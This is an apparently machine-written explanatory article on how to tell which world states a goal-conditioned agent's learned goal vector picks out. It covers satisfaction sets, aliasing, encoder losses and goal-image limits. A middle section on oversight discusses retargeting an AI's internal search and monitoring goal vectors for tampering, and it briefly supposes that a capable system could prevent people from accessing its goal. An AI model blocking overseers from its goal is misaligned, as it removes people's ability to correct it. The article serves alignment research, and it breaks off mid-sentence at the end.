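# Goal Vectors in Learned Embeddings and How to Find Out Which World States They Pick Out

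## What a goal vector is and what it means to know what it denotes

A goal-conditioned agent is a program that receives its goal as an input. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns a single task by trial and error, and its training favors situations that score highly under a reward function written by its designer. A goal-conditioned agent can do different tasks depending on the goal it is given, so one trained robot can put a cup on a shelf or close a drawer. The goal may be a pair of coordinates, which anyone can read. In many systems it is a goal vector, a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network has computed from a picture or a sentence. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, so a person cannot tell from reading them what the agent will treat as success.

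The encoder is the network that computes the goal vector. It is trained to turn an image, a state of the world or a sentence into a vector, and its outputs lie in the embedding space, also called the latent space. Its training determines which inputs get similar vectors. The agent also needs a scoring rule to measure how well a given state matches the goal vector. The rule is often the distance between the goal vector and the encoder's vector for the current state, where a smaller distance means a better match.

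Suppose a household robot puts away the washing-up. Its owner photographs the cutlery drawer as it should look, and an encoder turns the photograph into the goal vector. As the robot works, the same encoder turns each new camera image of the drawer into a vector, and the robot tries to bring that vector closer to the goal vector. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, built an early version of this, in which the agent's reward was the negative of the distance between the two vectors. Goal images now steer real robot arms. In a pick-and-place task described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the robot follows three goal images in sequence (the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place) and switches from one to the next after a fixed number of steps.

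An instruction works in much the same way, except that the goal and the state come from different kinds of input. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to operate a simulated Android phone on goals such as opening the calculator. They used CLIP, a pair of encoders (one for pictures, one for text) trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. After every action, the image encoder turns the screen into a vector, and the scoring rule takes the cosine of the angle between that vector and the instruction's vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The rule then compares this score with the scores of other possible instructions. If the calculator's share of the total exceeds a threshold, the agent receives its reward and the episode ends. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025),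 an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the general method of embedding a goal image or sentence and rewarding the agent for the similarity between that embedding and what it currently observes.

### Source, satisfaction set, pursued states

"What does this vector denote?" can be a question about where the vector came from, which states count as success, or what the agent does with the vector. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

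The source is the image, state or sentence from which the encoder produced the vector. Anyone who kept the photograph of the drawer knows the source. Some goal vectors have no source. During the practice phase of their method, Nair and colleagues drew vectors at random from a distribution fitted to earlier encodings and gave them to the agent as goals. When there is a source, it is usually narrower than the goal. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025), which uses the same drawer example, defines a task's goal as a subset of the possible states of the environment because washed cutlery has no single fixed position in the drawer.

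That subset idea has a standard form. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, attach to every goal *g* a predicate, a yes-or-no test f_g on states, and take the agent's goal to be any state *s* with f_g(s) = 1. In their box-pushing task the test is whether the box lies within a fixed tolerance of the target position. Where the arm has ended up and which way the box is turned do not matter. For a goal vector *z* the corresponding test runs through the encoder, and the states that pass it form the satisfaction set:

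S(z) = all states *s* with distance(encoder(*s*), *z*) ≤ *e*

where *e* is the tolerance. This set is the main object of study in what follows.

Under this definition, the vector alone does not determine the set, because changing the encoder, the distance or the tolerance changes which states pass even if *z* stays the same. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) accordingly defines a goal as a pair, an embedding and a function that measures progress towards it. In the phone experiment, the score for "calculator" also depends on which other instructions are on the comparison list. Baumli and colleagues used the same list throughout training, but with a different list the same sentence vector would have had a different satisfaction set. Many planning systems have no tolerance and only rank outcomes by distance,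 so a person has to choose *e* to get a set. Different values of *e* give nested sets, which shrink as *e* shrinks.

A goal vector's source is tied more closely to its satisfaction set when the source is a picture than when it is a sentence. If one deterministic encoder processes both the goal photograph and the later camera images, the photographed scene has distance zero from the goal and is always in the set. This guarantees only that one member. A sentence is not a state, so it has no guaranteed member, and a screen that plainly shows the open calculator may still fall below the similarity threshold. The wording of the sentence also matters. Baumli and colleagues got better agents from "Screenshot of [app] on Android" than from "Open [app]", although a phone's owner would mean the same thing by both. They suspect this is because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe how things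 look and seldom contain commands.

The remaining reading concerns the states the agent ends up pursuing. Colas and colleagues say that a goal gets its meaning from both the achievement function, which defines what achievement looks like, and the policy (the part of the agent that chooses actions), through what the agent does to get there. These can disagree even when the scoring rule is right. A latent planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome lies close to the goal vector, so it scores predictions rather than real outcomes. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) replayed a failed attempt at moving a cube in simulation and compared the chosen plan with another candidate that succeeded. The encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, with scores of 227.16 for the failure and 81.32 for the success (lower is better). The scores for the predicted outcomes were 2.87 and 55.00,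 respectively, so the planner chose the failing plan. Zeng and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a type of failure, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen.

Robots that follow written instructions can miss the goal far more often than occasional prediction errors would explain. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They kept the simulated scenes from training but gave the models new, feasible instructions. The strongest model they compared, π0.5, completed the instructed task in 13.2% of trials and the old training task for that scene in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Such models have no internal scoring rule, so an instruction has a satisfaction set only if someone supplies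 a test for it, which here is the benchmark's own success check.

Knowing the satisfaction set is different from knowing whether the agent pursues it. A person can study the set without running the agent, using the encoder, the scoring rule and a supply of states whose true condition is known, but studying pursuit requires running the agent in situations where its habits and its instructions call for different actions. Good results on familiar tasks are weak evidence for either. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the standard tasks with its instructions and in 69.1% with the instructions removed, so the scene alone could account for most of its success. The results were better in the phone experiment and its companion in a simulated house. The agent's true success rate rose with its score under CLIP, and although a steady gap remained between the two, Baumli and colleagues saw no point within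 their training budget at which the score kept rising while true success fell. Their goals came from a fixed list of things known to be achievable, which is a favorable setting for this test.

### A block and a lamp

A small example illustrates the satisfaction set. A scene contains a block at position *q* along a line and a lamp of brightness *n*, and the encoder outputs (0.1*q*, *n*). A person wants the block within 0.2 units of position 0 and does not care about the lamp. They set up the scene with the block at 0 and the lamp off, so the encoder produces the goal vector (0, 0). The scoring rule accepts any state whose embedding is within a straight-line distance of 0.2 from the goal vector.

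| Block *q* | Lamp *n* | Encoder output | Distance to goal | Scoring rule | The person's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | success | success |
| 2 | 0 | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | success | failure |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | (0.15, 0.1) | 0.18 | success | failure |
| 0 | 0.3 | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | failure | success |

A block two units from its place passes, although that is ten times further off than the person would allow, while a perfectly placed block fails because the lamp is slightly on. A state passes when (0.1*q*)² + *n*² ≤ 0.04, an ellipse that extends 2 units either way in block position but only 0.2 either way in brightness. If all positions and brightnesses were equally likely, the block would be where the person wants it in about an eighth of the states that pass. If the block starts at 5, an agent that stops as soon as a state passes can push it to 2 and leave it there.

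Changing the tolerance *e* does not help, because *e* must be below 0.2 to reject the block at 2 but at least 0.3 to accept the lamp at 0.3. At 0.3 or above, a block three units off also passes.

Yet the vector contains the block's exact position, since multiplying its first number by ten gives *q*. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict one known quantity from a vector, would quickly learn this multiplication and predict *q* perfectly. The person might then conclude that the goal vector specifies where the block should go, even though the block's position barely affects the distance.

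In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) prove the general version. For any positive correlation, however small, there is an embedding from which a linear formula recovers the state exactly but whose distances track the state less well than that. They call a direction's average contribution to the squared distance between two random embeddings its metric leverage, and show that it equals twice the variance along that direction. If block position and lamp brightness vary independently in the toy scene, each with variance 1, the block contributes 0.02 on average and the lamp 2, so the block accounts for about one per cent of the squared distance. The correlation between squared distance in the embedding and squared difference in block position is then about 0.01. Making the factor 0.1 smaller lowers the correlation further, while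 the probe only has to multiply by a larger number.

Changing the scoring rule fixes the toy case. If the rule multiplies the first number by ten and drops the second, the distance becomes the block's true displacement, and the same vector (0, 0) with the same tolerance now picks out exactly the states that the person had in mind. Nair and colleagues' reward allows such weights on the directions of the embedding. They tried weights based on the encoder's uncertainty, which had no information about which directions mattered for the task, and unweighted distance worked better in practice. Choosing good weights requires already knowing which directions encode the block and which encode the lamp.

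Both errors occur in trained systems. In another of the failures that Zeng and colleagues replayed, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its target and an alternative brought it to within 1.5 cm, but the encoder gave the worse outcome the lower planning cost, 207.37 against 345.24. In another case they changed only the look of the scene, leaving the robot, cube and goal where they were, and the robot failed. It succeeded when they restored the original look for just the first round of planning. The lamp problem affects image goals in general, because a photograph doesn't show which parts of it matter. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, note that a designer who wants only part of a state reproduced has to supply a mapping from full states to that part. Without one, an agent whose goal is a single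 vector for a scene with several objects has to bring all of them into place at once.

### Aliasing and off-distribution states

Aliasing occurs when an encoder gives the same or nearly the same vector to two states that differ in a way people care about. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, lists it among the ways a system's internal state can go wrong, and says that the main safety task at that stage is to preserve the distinctions on which decisions depend. The block at 0 and the block at 2 are nearly aliased, since their vectors differ by 0.2, which is within the tolerance. A better scoring rule can still distinguish them. But if the block may be red or blue and the encoder has no output for colour, a red and a blue block at the same position have identical vectors. No scoring rule that works on vectors can tell them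 apart, so anyone who wants the red block has to change the encoder.

In an intermediate case, the encoder registers a quantity, but too coarsely. Hara and Suzuki (2026) report in *Supervise What Decides Success* that all four latent planning models they examined encode the position of the robot's hand with an error larger than the task's definition of success allows.

A state is off-distribution when it is unlike the data on which the encoder and the agent were trained. Suppose the toy encoder is a neural network that was trained on blocks between −5 and 5 and learned the rule (0.1*q*, *n*) there. Its training does not determine what it outputs for a block at 60. It might output (6, *n*), which follows the rule and causes no problem. It might equally output (0.05, 0.1), which is at distance 0.11 from the goal. The satisfaction set would then have a second piece, far from the ellipse, in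 which the block has left the table. No amount of checking between −5 and 5 would reveal that piece.

Nair and colleagues remark that as an agent's policy improves, the agent can reach parts of the state space on which the encoder was never trained, where the encodings are arbitrary. They kept training the encoder on the states the agent visited, and this improved performance. The extra training helps with states the agent has already reached.

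### Inspectable and editable

Here, a goal vector is inspectable when a person can say which states are in its satisfaction set. As the block and lamp show, this requires more than knowing the vector's source or recovering quantities with a probe. A person may be able to describe the set accurately for ordinary scenes but have no idea about strange ones, so inspectability also depends on the range of scenes considered. An inspectable vector can still have the wrong satisfaction set. The toy vector is fully inspectable because the ellipse can be written down, but the ellipse is the wrong set for someone who wants the block in place.

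A goal vector is editable when a person can change it and predict how the set of world states it picks out will change. In the toy case, adding 0.1 to the first number slides the whole ellipse one unit along the line, so the goal (0.5, 0) is centred on a block at 5. But edits to this vector can only slide the ellipse. No pair of numbers denotes "block at 5, lamp at any brightness", so even a person who understands the vector completely cannot express that goal with it.

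For comparison, *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) gives the agent a goal in two parts. One is a reference state, written in named physical quantities such as the cube's position. The other is a query, a string of ones and zeros that marks which quantities count. A state meets the goal when its average squared difference from the reference, over only the marked quantities, is within a tolerance. If the query marks the block but not the lamp, a tolerance of 0.04 on the squared difference gives exactly the set that the person in the toy example wanted. Switching a one to a zero changes the set predictably, without changing the trained model. By the benchmark's own criterion, across the paper's simulated manipulation tasks, agents trained to match the whole state succeeded 24.5% of the time, agents trained with queries 55.0%, and agents trained on only the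 quantities that the benchmark checks 60.6%.

All of this depends on having the physical quantities already separated and named, which a camera image does not provide. Even with those quantities, the agent may fail to reach the goal. In one test, Vélez García and colleagues gave a single trained model several different goals by changing only the query. It did well on most of them but had difficulty with a query for the cube's full pose, even though it was clear which states would satisfy that query.

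## What is gained by giving the goal as a learned vector

A goal written in named quantities is easy to read, but for each new task an engineer has to decide which objects matter, how to describe their positions, and how a camera or another sensor will measure them. A goal vector saves most of this work, which is the main practical reason for using one.

Nair and colleagues give the example of a robot that meets different numbers of objects. A fixed list of coordinates has no natural way to handle this, but camera images all have the same number of pixels, and their encodings all have the same length. They trained a simulated arm in scenes with two pucks, then tested it in scenes with none, one or two, and it did as well as when both pucks were always present.

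The embedding also supplies a training signal. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the current image and the goal image is a poor measure of progress, because two very similar arrangements of objects can produce very different pixels. In a simulated pushing task, an agent rewarded for closeness in the embedding learned faster than one rewarded for closeness in pixels.

### Practicing on sampled goals

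These results came from a method called reinforcement learning with imagined goals. Its encoder compresses the camera images, provides the distance used as the reward, and makes it possible to generate practice goals.

The encoder is trained as part of a variational autoencoder, alongside a decoder that learns to rebuild the image from the vector. Training also keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so a random draw from that distribution tends to resemble the encoding of a plausible image.

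Training begins with a robot moving at random while a camera records it. Nair and colleagues recorded 100 images for a simulated reaching task and 10,000 for their other tasks. They train the autoencoder on the images, encode them all, and fit a bell curve to each coordinate of the resulting vectors. At the start of every practice episode, they draw a goal vector from the fitted curves for the agent to reach, so nobody has to think of goals or photograph them.

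The learning algorithm then reuses each recorded movement with other goals. A movement that made no progress toward the original goal may have brought the arm closer to another, and the program can compute the reward for the new goal because the reward is only a distance between two vectors. Half of the substitute goals are newly sampled, and the rest are states that the robot reached later in the same episode, a technique from Andrychowicz and colleagues. The autoencoder periodically trains again on a mixture of old and new images. After training, a person supplies a photograph and the encoder turns it into the goal.

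In simulation, this agent came closer to its goals than the earlier methods that Nair and colleagues adapted, and it nearly matched an agent that received the true positions of the objects. With two pucks it did better than that agent, probably because learning got stuck in local optima of the reward based on true positions. A physical arm learned to reach for a target in about an hour of practice. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000 recorded steps. In 15 test pushes, the puck stopped 4.5 cm from its target on average, against 14.9 cm for a version of hindsight experience replay that learned directly from pixels.

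Kaelbling had studied goal-reaching agents in 1993, and other researchers had used learned embeddings as an agent's view of the world, usually with a true reward or human demonstrations to learn from. Nair and colleagues combined the two approaches. To their knowledge, no earlier method that learns without predicting the consequences of its actions could train on a real robot from a single goal image with no access to object positions or an outside reward.

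This saving also makes progress harder to check. The program had no access to the real puck's position, so during training Nair and colleagues could plot only the distance in the embedding, and they had to measure the final positions by hand. When the puck's position isn't recorded, a falling distance is the only sign of progress, and it comes from the encoder whose reliability is in question.

### The argument from a known location

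People who care about overseeing AI systems have a different reason to like goal vectors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent pursues the goal that its goal input specifies.
2. The goal input is a vector in a known place, where people can read it and overwrite it.
3. People can log, compare, swap and check whatever they can read and overwrite.
4. Therefore people can inspect and edit the agent's objective.

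We know where the goal vector is because the agent is designed to take it as input. Experiments are needed to find out whether the agent pursues that goal, and the robots that Fang and colleagues tested mostly did not when the instruction was new.

Even if the agent does pursue its goal input, the conclusion still doesn't follow, because it is about the objective and the log shows only numbers. Suppose the household robot's log shows a new goal vector at nine o'clock. The operator can see that the numbers changed and can put the old ones back, but can't tell from the log whether the new vector specifies a tidy drawer or an empty one.

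The argument also assumes that people can tell which world states the vector picks out, given the encoder and scoring rule in use. To edit the vector, they must also predict how that set of states will change when the numbers change. Replacing the vector with the embedding of a known photograph is a weak form of editing, since only the photographed scene is sure to be in the new set.

A program can check whether a goal vector equals an approved one without any information about which world states either vector picks out. That information is needed to check whether the vector is safe to pursue.

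### Retargeting the search

The same gap appears in proposals for far more capable systems. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes finding a goal input inside AI systems that were not built with one. He assumes that the system develops an internal concept of something people would be glad to have as its target, such as the user's intention. He also assumes that it develops a general-purpose search process, a part of the network that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan for reaching the one it is given. With good enough interpretability tools (methods for working out what the parts of a network compute), people would locate both and make the concept the input to the search process. He calls this retargeting the search.

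The plan removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves a system with a different objective from the one its designers rewarded. People set the target directly, so they no longer depend on training to instill it. Wentworth also likes the plan's simplicity, because its weak points are mostly easy to see. It leaves open which target to choose, and he thinks it is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

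A goal-conditioned agent already has the input that Wentworth would have to search for, but it lacks the other ingredient, a concept whose meaning people know. Wentworth expects that people will have to write the target in the AI's internal language of concepts, and he guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express there than "human values". His yearly update, *The Plan* (2025), keeps the same order of work: first clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction to get interpretability that generalizes robustly, then look for a good target among the AI's concepts, then retarget. Most of this work is meant to supply the concept that the goal-conditioned agent lacks.

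Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, places this proposal in a wider family, in which a system first learns about the world by any method and people then choose its goals from the concepts it has formed. He compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. We could show it many kind acts and hope it draws the right lesson, but if we could partly read its mind, we could instead say "that!" whenever it thought of something like kindness. Herd expects the chosen concepts to be better than any that rewards could build, because a reward is a single number for how good an outcome was, while learning by prediction uses detailed information about what happened. He admits that nobody can fully know a deep network's representations, and that what they mean in practice changes if any part of the network keeps learning. He therefore favors goals that keep people in control, such as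 doing what the user means and checking first.

Steven Byrnes's 2023 version edits the part of an agent that rates its possible plans, so that plans involving one learned concept, such as human flourishing, get a very high rating. To find the concept, people might play videos to the agent and note which activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) appear when somebody says "human flourishing". Byrnes noted that those activations might instead represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. In *My AGI safety research*, at the end of 2025, he wrote that approaches of this type have severe issues that may not be solvable. He worried most that they clash with continuous learning and with changes in the situations an agent meets.

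Critics also doubt that changing the target is enough. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Mark Xu gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized rules of thumb for judging which positions are likely to win. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, those rules and its table of solved endgames would no longer help. Wentworth's answer to this kind of objection is that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide wherever the exit is.

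Goal-conditioned agents offer some support for both. Training on thousands of sampled goals gives an agent the flexibility that Wentworth describes, but only within the range of goals sampled. Given a vector from outside that range, the agent may have the right target but lack the skill to reach it.

A search process can call itself on smaller problems, so many goals may pass through the same input. In another exchange under the post, Wentworth says that only the outermost call needs a new target. Robots that follow a sequence of goal images also receive several goals through one input. A log of the current vector may show "object in the gripper" when the purpose is to put the object on a shelf, so an overseer needs the whole sequence.

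*The pointer resolution problem* (2024) adds that a network learns its concepts only as precisely as its training required. Retargeting a system to such a concept would probably work until the system learned finer distinctions and the concept could extend to new cases in several ways. The same doubt applies to goal vectors outside the training data.

### An agent without a goal input

Many agents have no goal input. If an agent learns from one fixed reward, its objective, if it has one, is somewhere in its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, and may not be in any one place. By default, the first very capable systems may be a tangle of mechanisms with no separate goal. Such a system might later develop a "goal slot", a distinct place that holds its goal, as it resolves conflicts among its own tendencies, but by then it could be capable enough to stop people from accessing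 it. If so, building a system that has a goal slot and keeps it is a hard problem, separate from deciding what goal to put there.

*Searching for Goals* (2025), a project from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), took up Wentworth's idea on a small scale. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, where it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to complete a series of achievements. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

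The project first trained linear probes to predict, from the agent's activations, which of several plausible goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw game state, because the state and the agent's inventory often make the next sensible action obvious. Adding the activation probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. The project concluded that the agent does not represent these goals explicitly. The similar accuracy of the two sets of probes is weak evidence for this. A network computes its activations from its observations, so the activations can contain little information that the observations lack, and similar accuracy shows only that the network has not made the goals easier to predict. The failure to redirect the agent is stronger evidence, although it too covers only goals that a linear probe could find.

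Changing the weights worked better. The project trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and with a penalty on large changes to the weights. It then copied the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained agent.

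The project interprets this as a partial success. The copied weights seem to strengthen reflexes the agent already had, such as gathering coal when coal is near, and the project found no sign of a long-range plan that could be given a new goal. Each goal had its own weights, with no common set that could be used for any chosen goal. The method also needs a retrained agent to copy from, so it can't specify a goal that no agent has been trained to pursue. By contrast, one can try to redirect a goal-conditioned agent by replacing a single vector.

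This is one small agent in one game, and others may differ. The project's other examples are a maze-solving agent whose behavior Mini and colleagues (2023) changed by altering a feature inside it, and an agent that turned out to plan several steps ahead, in an environment that made retargeting infeasible. According to the project, language-model agents may be easier to redirect because their training text may have taught them goals about almost anything.

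### What an unreadable vector is still good for

One commenter on Wentworth's post complained that retargeting cannot use weak interpretability tools at all. This is less of a problem for an agent built with a goal input, because we can run several useful checks using only the numbers in the vectors.

The simplest benefit is that a monitor can detect a change in the goal. It stores the vector at the start of a run and compares it with the agent's goal input at every step. If any number differs, the monitor can stop the robot or restore the original. This catches software faults and tampering even if nobody knows what the vector means.

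The same comparison can show that two runs had the same goal, as long as the log includes more than the vector. Nair and colleagues keep retraining their encoder, so the same vector can pick out different states later. Suppose the encoder for the block and lamp changes from (0.1*q*, *n*) to (0.2*q*, *n*). The vector (0.5, 0) was centred on a block at 5 and is now centred on one at 2.5. A useful log therefore records the encoder version, scoring rule and tolerance alongside the vector. If all four match, the satisfaction sets are identical.

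We can conclude much less when the vectors differ. Two photographs of the same tidy drawer, taken in morning and evening light, will usually have slightly different vectors. The size of the difference is also a poor measure of how much the sources differ, as the block and lamp showed. Equal vectors don't prove that the sources are the same either, because different sources can have the same vector (aliasing).

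If a goal vector was encoded from a source such as a photograph, a person can keep the source and encode it again. Nair and colleagues' encoder outputs a bell curve for each number in the vector, and they use the centre of each curve as the encoding, so the same photograph gives the same vector as long as the encoder stays fixed. If the result matches the vector in the agent, the goal came from the approved photograph. However, people approved what they saw in the photograph, which may differ from what the encoder captured.

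A known vector also makes experiments possible. An overseer can change the goal while keeping the scene fixed, to test whether the agent's behavior responds to its goal input. The overseer can also test the same goal in many scenes, record the results for that vector, and allow only vectors with good results. Those results are evidence about scenes like the ones tested. With the Craftax agent, an overseer can compare the weights before and after more training, but a difference might reflect a new objective, a new skill or nothing important.

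These checks help least with goals that an agent samples for itself. Such goals have no source to encode again, and the agent almost never samples the same vector twice, so no record builds up for any one vector.

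## Choosing what to encode and with which encoder

To set a goal vector, someone must first choose a source, such as a photograph or a sentence, and an encoder to process it. Both choices limit what the goal can mean, because the vector can only contain details that are in the source, and the encoder may lose some of those.

### What a goal image contains and what it omits

A photograph of the tidy cutlery drawer also records things the owner doesn't care about, such as the morning light, the robot's arm at the edge of the frame and a tea towel on the counter. *RT-Sketch* (2024) calls goal images over-specified and written instructions ambiguous, and proposes hand-drawn sketches, since a person sketching the drawer can leave out the towel. In simple settings, the sketch-following robot did about as well as robots that followed images or sentences. It did better when the instruction was ambiguous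 or the scene contained distracting objects.

Extra content in a goal can mislead an agent even in scenes like those it trained on. *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026) compares a robot policy given a goal image with one given a more abstract visual prompt. With three objects in the scene, the prompted policy succeeded in 70% of trials at moving and grouping objects, while the goal-image policy dropped to 40%. The paper's hypothesis is that people accidentally nudge neighboring objects when arranging the scene for the goal photograph, and that these shifts distract the policy.

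One remedy is to mark the part of the goal image that matters. *Attacca* (2026) gives the agent a goal image with a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that picks out the target object. The mask selects pixels, much as the query of Vélez García and colleagues selects named quantities.

Often the goal can't be photographed because the scene doesn't exist yet. An image generator can then edit the current camera image to match a written instruction. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) tested which features of these images matter to a robot. They gave goal images from different generators to two fixed policies in a simulated benchmark, CALVIN, and scored the images on 15 properties. Policy success correlated strongly with whether the image showed the right object in the right final state (rank correlation about 0.9) and almost not at all with photorealism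 (about 0). On chains of five steps, one policy succeeded 30.9% of the time with images from a small open generator that they had fine-tuned, and 4.4% with images from Gemini 3 Pro, a large commercial system. On a second simulated benchmark, SIMPLER-Bridge, Gemini's images worked best.

When a model generates the source, people also need to check it for unrequested changes. If the instruction is "put the apple in the drawer" and the generator also moves a cup, the cup's new position becomes part of the goal.

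Goal images also leave things out. A photograph of a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the knife is inside, so every encoder gives both states the same vector.

Wang, Darrell and colleagues (2026), in *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control*, studied an extreme case, video from a head-worn camera. The wearer's body is mostly out of frame, so an image of the view from the goal position gives little information about how the body should be posed. They trained a policy on recordings of people wearing camera glasses and motion-capture suits. The policy produces two seconds of movement for 15 joints, and its error is the average distance between where the joints end up and where they should be.

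| What the policy receives | Error without a goal | Error with the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image, basic policy | 40.5 cm | 39.2 cm |
| Goal image, improved network | 38.4 cm | 36.7 cm |
| Goal image, improved network and current body pose | 33.7 cm | 32.3 cm |
| Waypoints, improved network and current body pose | 33.1 cm | 24.3 cm |

Waypoints are four colored dots, drawn on the current camera image, that mark where the pelvis, head and hands should go. Wang and colleagues report an 8.8 cm improvement from waypoints over no goal at all. The improvement over the best policy with a goal image is 8.0 cm. The test somewhat favors the dots because a program computes them from the recorded goal pose, so they contain part of the answer.

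Wang and colleagues then checked whether the image or the policy was responsible for the poor results. A policy that received the goal pose came within 10.5 cm of it. A network that estimated the goal pose from the goal image was off by 27.9 cm. They conclude that the goal pose can't be identified from the goal image. The 27.9 cm error comes from one network, and a better one might come closer, but no network can reliably recover the arm's position from an image that contains no trace of the arm.

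The missing information also causes planning errors. In another experiment, a program searched for actions whose predicted view resembled the goal image. Searching over individual joint movements found views closer to the goal image than searching over waypoints did, but it left the body further from the goal pose, at 61.6 cm against 37.4 cm. Many wrong poses can produce a view that looks right, and a slight turn of the head can make a correct pose look wrong. The waypoint search's final error was about 40% lower. The abstract's figure of 3.8 times lower error compares how much each search improved on the starting distance of 70.4 cm.

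Waypoints are also easier to inspect, because a person can see where the dots are. The policy still uses a learned encoder to turn the marked picture into a vector. Four dots don't specify which way the head should turn, and they can't mark a place outside the current view.

### What each training loss keeps

An encoder tends to keep details in the vector that help lower its loss, the number that training reduces. It may drop other details, though it can also keep some by accident.

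For a variational autoencoder, the type that Nair and colleagues used, a common form of the loss for an image *x*, its vector *z* and the rebuilt image *x′* is

loss = ‖*x* − *x′*‖² + β · KL(q(*z*|*x*) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term adds up the pixel errors. The second penalizes the encoder's distribution for *z* for differing from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much detail the vector can hold. The vector therefore tends to encode whatever changes many pixels. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a fork that covers 12 pixels takes up 0.3% of the image, while dimming the lamp changes nearly all of it. Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, object that generative models have to account for the entire observation, including parts that don't matter for any decision.

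A single vector for a whole scene can also mix up the properties of several objects. Zadaianchuk and colleagues still train their encoder to reproduce the image, but the encoder gives each object separate numbers for its presence, position and appearance. The agent practices on goals that pair one object's appearance with a new position, and at test time it works through the objects in the goal image one by one. A person can read a position from such a goal far more easily than from a whole-scene vector, if the encoder separates the objects correctly.

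Many agents instead use an encoder that someone else trained on a large image collection, and keep its weights frozen while the agent learns. DINO, a family of encoders from Meta, is a common choice. These encoders are trained to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, with colors altered and some crops blurred. The encoder therefore keeps what the crops have in common, mostly the picture's content, and may ignore color casts, blur and exact framing. Later versions also predict the features of hidden patches from visible ones, which preserves more information about where things are. Averaging the patches into one vector can lose that information, so Wang and colleagues used a DINO encoder but kept the patches separate until a later stage.

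Frozen encoders reduce the effect of appearance but don't remove it. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested agents in simulated houses, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. When only the goal object's appearance changed, success fell from 0.94 to 0.58 for an agent that had trained its encoder and policy together with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Agents with frozen encoders kept a success rate of at least 0.82. New surface materials affected every type of agent, but the size of the effect varied by house. Averaged over agent types, success fell from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another, so a test in a single house would have given a poor estimate of how much surfaces matter.

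A joint-embedding predictive architecture predicts vectors instead of pixels. Its encoder turns part of an image or video into a vector, and a second network uses that vector to predict the vector of a hidden or later part. The loss is the difference between the predicted and actual vectors. Unpredictable detail, such as the flicker of a screen, adds error, so the encoder can lower its loss by leaving it out of the vector. Steady features are easy to predict, so a lamp that stays on may take up much of the vector.

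This loss has a trivial solution, because an encoder that gives every image the same vector makes prediction perfect. Designers have to add something that rules this out, and their choice also affects which details survive. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-GoalNet*, combine a prediction loss with a second term, computed on successful demonstrations:

max(0, β + ‖*z*ₜ₊₁ − *z*_goal‖ − ‖*z*ₜ − *z*_goal‖)

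This term is positive whenever a step fails to bring the vector closer to the goal vector by at least β. Zhou and colleagues found that β = 0 was enough, but a constant encoder would then make both terms zero. They also train the system to imitate the demonstrated actions, which discourages a constant output because the right action depends on the goal.

Encoders based on temporal distance learn how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) compares this with the cosine similarity between whole-image vectors, which depends heavily on the robot's own position. The robot can easily match that position, so the resulting policies ignore the objects. Temporal distance puts more weight on the objects, because the robot can move its arm back in a few steps. For the same reason, it gives little weight to anything quick to change.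 If the lamp is one press of a switch away from its desired state, a tolerance of two steps accepts a lamp in the wrong state.

Ghosh and colleagues use actions instead of time. They first train a policy π that can reach many goals, then define the distance between two goals *s*₁ and *s*₂ by how differently the policy acts when pursuing them, averaged over starting states *s*:

D(*s*₁, *s*₂) = E_s [ KL(π(a|*s*, *s*₁) ‖ π(a|*s*, *s*₂)) + KL(π(a|*s*, *s*₂) ‖ π(a|*s*, *s*₁)) ]

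They train the encoder so that straight-line distances between vectors match D. In their example, two neighboring houses get distant vectors because a car has to take different roads to reach them. Two goals that always call for the same actions get the same vector, even if they differ in a way a person cares about.

For image *i* in a batch, with image vector *u*ᵢ and caption vectors *v*ⱼ, CLIP's loss is

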